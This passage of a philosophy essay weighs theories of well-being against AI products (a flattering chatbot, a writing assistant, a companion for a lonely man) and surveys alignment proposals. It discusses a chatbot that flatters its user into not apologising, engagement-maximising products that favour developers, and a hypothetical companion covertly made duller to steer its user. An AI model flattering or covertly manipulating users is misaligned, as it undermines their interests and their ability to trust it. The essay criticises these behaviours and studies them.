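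Suppose that Karl was in the wrong and that a franker chatbot would have persuaded him to apologise. He wants praise at strength 3 and his daughter's trust at strength 8. With the flattering chatbot he gets only the praise, and scores 3 − 8 = −5. With the frank one he would have got only her trust, and scored 8 − 3 = 5. He feels satisfied, but his desire for her trust is unmet, so on the simple account the flattery harmed him by 10.

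Some desire theorists count only outcomes that a person is aware of. Karl's unnoticed loss then no longer lowers his score, which rises to 3. But he would still have scored 5 in a life where his daughter trusted him and he knew it, so the flattery harmed him by 2.

The simple account counts Karl as harmed by the chatbot unless he wants praise more than he wants his daughter's trust. An informed-desire theorist can add that few people value praise once they know it is flattery. Karl may also be typical in choosing against his own wishes without noticing. The people studied in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) asked for truthfulness more than for anything else, yet sometimes picked answers that contained more errors.

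On the autonomy account, Karl's preference for this adviser is suspect because he would probably give it up if he learned why he had it. On an objective-list account, he has lost some knowledge and part of a close relationship. All four accounts therefore count him as harmed if he cared enough about what he lost.

### Lena

Lena resembles Ana after Ana's school closed. If Lena's wish to write had a strength of 6 and faded without another desire replacing it, the simple desire account implies that the AI system has left her 6 points worse off. If she now spends her free mornings painting, and wants to paint as much as she would otherwise have wanted to write, the system has left her no worse off overall.

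More information might not make Lena want to write again. Unlike the servant, who has never lived freely, she wrote her own column for years and knows what that was like. But she may not have noticed that she used to work out her opinions by drafting them, or that she now finds it harder to build an argument. If learning this would make her want to write again, an informed-desire theorist can count the loss as a harm.

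Whether the autonomy account counts Lena as harmed depends on how she stopped wanting to write. She may know that the software made her lazy and not mind, in which case her preference isn't covert. But if she began to dislike writing only after she became bad at it, her preference for AI drafts is adaptive, because losing her skill took away the alternative. She may also have had little choice about using the software if her editor doubled her workload. Denton and colleagues point out that when AI speeds up work, employers may expect more of it, until people can't do without a tool they first chose to use.

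An objective-list theorist has to decide what was good about Lena's writing. Many lists include achievement or the use of one's mind. Denton and colleagues report that people who work with AI can still feel that the result is theirs if they keep control of the main ideas. So Lena may lose little if a tool only tidies her sentences, but a good deal if it also chooses her topics and opinions. She might make up for that loss by, for example, learning to paint well.

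### Walter

Walter wants conversation in the evenings, and he gets it. Suppose he doesn't also want someone to care about him, which the companion can't do. He knows he is talking to a program, and after sixty years of having friends he knows what human company is like. He finds the program more patient. In that case, his informed desires are the ones he already has.

Suppose also that without the companion he would have made new friends and been equally satisfied with them. On the simple and informed-desire accounts, the companion has not harmed him. On an objective-list account that includes friendship, it probably has, because he now has no friends, and without it he would have had friends and just as much pleasure.

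Defenders of the autonomy account disagree about Walter. If endorsing a preference on reflection makes it his own, then this preference is his own. If its origin matters, Elster would ask whether it formed without Walter noticing when the bus stopped running, and Enoch would ask whether the council owed him a bus service. Colburn would ask whether Walter could learn the true cause and keep the preference. Even if the preference isn't his own, it would be odd to say that the evenings do him no good, since he would miss them badly.

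The table shows whether each account implies that the product harmed the user.

| | Simple desire | Informed desire | Autonomy | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | Yes, if mere urges don't count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karl | Yes, if he wanted his daughter's trust more than praise | Yes, if the facts would make him want frank advice | Yes | Yes |
| Lena | Only if nothing she wants as much has taken writing's place | Only if the facts would revive her wish to write | Only if she turned against writing because she could no longer do it | Yes, unless other goods make up for it |
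| Walter, who would otherwise have made friends | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

The accounts would mostly give the same verdict on Lena if we knew more about her, but they still differ on Walter even though we have already settled the facts of his case.

### Loneliness or friends?

Walter might not have made friends without the companion. He might have spent his evenings in silence, wanting company and not getting it. Here are some invented scores for the three lives. The scores in the first row are based on the desires he would have while living each life.

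| | Silence | The companion | Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By his desires | −6 | 8 | 8 |
| By a list of goods | 2 | 5 | 9 |

If he would otherwise have had no one to talk to, the companion has benefited him on both accounts, by 14 points on one and 3 on the other. If he would otherwise have had friends, it has made no difference to how well his desires are satisfied, but it has harmed him by 4 points on the list. Showing that companions are bad for lonely people therefore requires evidence about what those people would otherwise have done, as well as a theory of well-being.

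Perhaps nobody knows what Walter would have done without the companion. Suppose he had a 30 per cent chance of making friends and would otherwise have stayed alone. By the list, his expected well-being without it was 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1, less than the 5 he has with it. A relative who used the list to decide whether to buy it for him should have bought it unless Walter's chance of making friends was above about 43 per cent. A relative who used Walter's desires should have bought it unless he was certain to make friends, and even then buying it would have done no harm.

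Even if the companion has benefited Walter, his lack of options may still be bad for him. Measured by the list, cutting the bus would have harmed him by 7 without the companion and harms him by 4 with it. Measured by his desires, the harm falls from 14 to zero. If a subscription costs less than a bus, a council that measured well-being by satisfaction could cut the bus, give its lonely residents companions and report that nobody had lost anything. Sen objected to this kind of reasoning about people who have learned to want little, and here the council would also be supplying the product that changed what they want.

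The comparison also depends on when we begin it. Denton and colleagues warn that a companion that never gets angry or needs anything back may make a person less able to put up with other people. Walter might still have enjoyed a talkative neighbour in his first month with the companion, but may find her unbearable by his third year. If we begin the comparison on an evening in that third year, he is better off with the companion, because switching it off would leave him alone. But if he would have befriended the neighbour had he never bought it, the companion has harmed him on the list of goods, even though taking it away now would harm him again.

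A different companion might have served Walter better. Denton and colleagues also report that practising a difficult conversation with an AI system can make people more confident when they have it with a person. Suppose the company first made a companion that helped him rehearse a call to an old friend, then replaced it with one that talked only about itself because that version kept people online for longer. If the first version would have led him back to his friends, the replacement harmed him by 4 on the list, although he is still better off than he would have been with no product.

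### What alignment researchers propose

In AI research, "alignment" means making AI systems act in accordance with people's intentions or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gave adaptation as a reason not to base alignment on revealed preferences. People's choices may reflect entrenched discrimination, in which case a system that responds to them would act on compromised data. If it learned from the servant's behaviour, for example, it might help her serve more efficiently.

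*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) mentions adaptation only briefly, as one of several reasons why revealed preferences aren't enough. Gabriel and colleagues would judge an assistant by how it treats the user, the developer and society. It is misaligned if, for example, it disproportionately favours the developer at the user's expense, as Rosa's feed seems to. It can also be misaligned if it harms the user and nobody gains. Their example is the long-term loss of cognitive skills, which may describe Lena. Principles the public reaches through fair deliberation would determine what counts as disproportionate.

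Gabriel and colleagues want assistants to serve users' well-being, but instead of choosing between the main theories of it, they ask developers to be open about their assumptions. They also note that users may adapt to an assistant in ways that make the original measures of well-being useless, so high scores from Walter after three years might not mean what they meant at first. Their framework can be used to explain what is wrong with Rosa's feed without a theory of well-being, because she agrees that she is losing out. It can't be used to determine whether the companion is bad for Walter until somebody decides whether friendship is good for a man who doesn't want it.

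*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies Baber's term "preferentist" to the dominant approach in AI, which treats alignment as satisfying preferences. The paper rejects that approach partly because people's preferences change and conflict, and partly because people construct them from reasons and values that a list of preferences leaves out. It proposes instead to hold each system to the norms of its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should behave as a good assistant would.

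This proposal doesn't depend on any particular theory of well-being. We expect a good accountant to warn us about a bad investment, but not to decide what makes our lives worth living. By that standard, Karl's chatbot did its job badly. The norms for a companion are harder to agree on. One person might say it should behave like a good friend, who would want Walter to have other friends too, while another might say it is only entertainment. Stakeholders could perhaps agree on a rule that companions shouldn't discourage users from seeing other people, even if they disagreed about whether Walter's life is missing anything.

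*Constructive Alignment* includes a target for well-being that combines objective flourishing with preference satisfaction. The paper adds five constraints because nobody can observe this target directly, and a system might change people while trying to improve its estimate of it. The third column shows how the constraints might apply here.

| Constraint | What the system must do | Whose product might break it |
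|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Avoid creating much conflict between a person's short-term wants and her deeper commitments | Rosa's |
| Reflective endorsement | Leave her without much dissatisfaction when she looks back | Rosa's |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to factual errors that shape her preferences | Karl's |
| Empowerment | Keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants | Perhaps Lena's |
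| Bounded influence | Keep changes in her preferences, compared with some baseline, within a limit | Perhaps Lena's and Walter's |

The second constraint judges the past by the preferences a person ends up with. If τ is the course of events, θ_T is her preferences at the end and D is how dissatisfied they make her with those events, the system must ensure that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where ε is the most dissatisfaction we are willing to allow. Walter's companion passes easily because he now prefers it, and the desire machine would pass for the same reason.

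The companion also passes most of the other tests. Walter's preferences don't conflict, he has no false beliefs about the companion, and he is clear about what he wants. The remaining test is bounded influence, which the companion may fail. Without it, Walter would have gone on longing for people, so it has changed his preferences a great deal, and the constraint may rule it out even though the alternative was loneliness. *Constructive Alignment* concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Loneliness may be another such case, but somebody still has to decide which changes are improvements.

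In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), researchers from several universities and AI companies, go further and argue that AI should actively help people to flourish as well as avoid harming them. They note that users may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. They suggest judging an AI system partly by whether it helps a person finish a task while teaching her to do it, or at least to supervise it expertly, which would suit Lena. They would also like a system to remember a user's long-term projects and give them priority over impulsive requests, which might help Rosa get to bed.

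Laukkonen and colleagues describe hedonic, desire-based, objective-list and perfectionist theories. Perfectionist theories identify flourishing with virtue and the excellent use of human capacities. They don't choose one theory, because they think flourishing depends on how all these elements interact. Developing virtues, for example, helps people achieve meaningful goals, which brings satisfaction and then happiness. The elements may well support each other like this in many lives, but Walter has satisfaction and happiness without the relationships. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that designers can't avoid making a moral choice where values are fundamentally opposed.

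Denton and colleagues think the basic mistake is relying on short-term reactions. They would judge AI by its effects over months and years on people's thinking, relationships, emotions, and sense of identity and agency. This looks like an objective list on which feeling good is one entry among several, although they don't want to replace immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. They warn that developers of recommender systems have tried to look further ahead by measuring whether users stay for years, which is still a measure of engagement. Walter would score very well on that measure, and even higher if he had nobody else to talk to.

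*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) comes closest to combining Nussbaum's thresholds with the comparative account. Ruan worries that an AI system can become very good at satisfying "wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". She measures a product's value by the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, and she doesn't let gains in one area make up for falling below a critical threshold in another. On this view, Walter's pleasure in his evenings can't by itself justify the companion. We would have to ask whether the companion has left him more or less able to have human company if he wanted it.

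### A company with its own list

Suppose the company that makes Walter's companion decides that friendship is good for him and limits his time with the companion to an hour a day. He was satisfied before, and he may reasonably ask why the company should decide this for him. Nussbaum meant her list for governments that citizens can vote out, and Khader's aid workers talk to the women they want to help, whereas the company would send Walter a message that his time was up.

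He might not even get that, because the company could make the companion slightly duller after the first hour, and he would think he had lost interest. Laukkonen and colleagues worry about systems that covertly steer people like this for their supposed benefit. They contrast "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets a person's goals, with "consented guidance", where she asks a system to help her live up to her own. Governments can also impose goals. Laukkonen and colleagues cite Chinese rules that require generative AI to conform to "core socialist values".

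A company also has mixed motives, since the firm that limits Walter's evenings for his own good might sell him extra hours at a higher price. Its decisions also reach further than those of an aid worker, whose mistake affects one village. A change to a popular product affects millions of people who may have little in common.

But a company that avoids choosing a list of goods still isn't neutral about people's values. When engineers decide how much weight to give to hearts and how much to helpfulness, they decide how far a user's approval should shape the product. Training a chatbot on approval alone would also reflect a view of what is good for people, and a rather implausible one.

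Not every protective measure overrides someone's wishes. If Walter's companion stops making him feel guilty when he says goodbye, he can still talk to it as long as he likes. Reminding Rosa of the time helps her do what she already means to do. Candid advice may disappoint Karl, but it gives him a better chance of keeping his daughter's trust. The objection is much stronger against refusing Lena a draft until she has written a page herself, or against Walter's one-hour limit, because Lena and Walter know what they want and don't feel torn about it.

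The limit might not even achieve its purpose. If Walter has nobody to ring when his hour is up, he will spend the rest of the evening in silence and be worse off by both the list of goods and his own desires. As with Amy's tennis, taking away something he loves could simply add to his losses.

### Leaving it to the user

A company could avoid imposing its own standards by relying on what users endorse on reflection. *Position* (2026), which opposes aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences, uses this idea to defend a minimum standard for AI. It argues that the standard isn't alien to users, because on reflection people want an AI that is accurate rather than flattering and competent rather than merely reassuring. This is plausible for Karl, and also for Rosa, who would see with little reflection that she would rather sleep. But Walter has reflected and endorses his companion. If the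 company accepts his answer, it has no reason to change anything. To insist that he would answer differently after better reflection, it would have to explain what "better" means without assuming that friendship is good for him.

Before Walter's first conversation, the company could explain that some people come to prefer the companion to human company and ask whether he would accept that risk. If he said no, the company would later have a reason to hold back that came from his own wishes. But as with the would-be lawyer, it isn't obvious that his earlier wishes should overrule his present ones. He might also have been lonely enough at the start to agree to anything.

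Going by stated preferences is simpler, and it would help people whose choices don't match what they say. The company could give more weight to Karl's request for the truth than to his high ratings. Some requests are also too complicated for ratings to capture. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes people who want an AI to do something only when they ask. An engineer who knows only which of two replies a person picked can't infer that rule.

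People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment in which people favoured a medical treatment when researchers described its results in terms of survival, but not when they described the same results in terms of mortality. Walter might say yes if the company asked whether he would like to see more of his old friends, and also if it asked whether he was happy with his evenings as they are, so the company's choice of question could determine whether he appears to want a change. If he says plainly and consistently that he prefers the companion, his stated preferences support the product as firmly as his behaviour does.

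Control over settings works best for people whose own desires conflict. Rosa could tell the app at breakfast to stop at half past ten and not to let her change the limit until morning. This is precommitment, and the company would only be carrying out her instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues similarly say that people should be free to choose either a system that supports their long-term development or one that just follows instructions. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that an assistant could offer several plans that balance a person's goals differently and let her choose.

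Karl could choose a frank adviser, but he may well prefer the flattering one, as most people did in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Lena and Walter are content with their settings, so they have no reason to open the menu. The company therefore still has to choose the defaults, and in effect it chooses for everyone who never changes them.

Preserving alternatives differs from the other replies because it doesn't require Walter to have a complaint. The companion could avoid criticizing his friends, encourage him when he mentions calling one, and help him keep up the habits he needs for spending time with people. Lena's software could occasionally offer to comment on her draft instead of supplying its own, so she could still write if she ever wanted to. Both could say no, and if they always did, the company would have added very little to their lives, but it would have avoided making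 their present preferences irreversible.

How much this benefits Walter again depends on the account of well-being. On the simple desire account, an old friend's number doesn't benefit him unless he comes to want to use it. On Baber's version, it may make him better off already, because he could easily have wanted to see his friends and would then have been able to. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship itself, and not just the opportunity for it, will think he benefits only if he rings his friend.

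It also protects Walter in case the company closes, or he falls ill and wants somebody to sit with him. He would then be much better off if one or two people still knew him. But the company can do only part of this, because friendships need other people with time to spare, and someone would still have to restore the bus.
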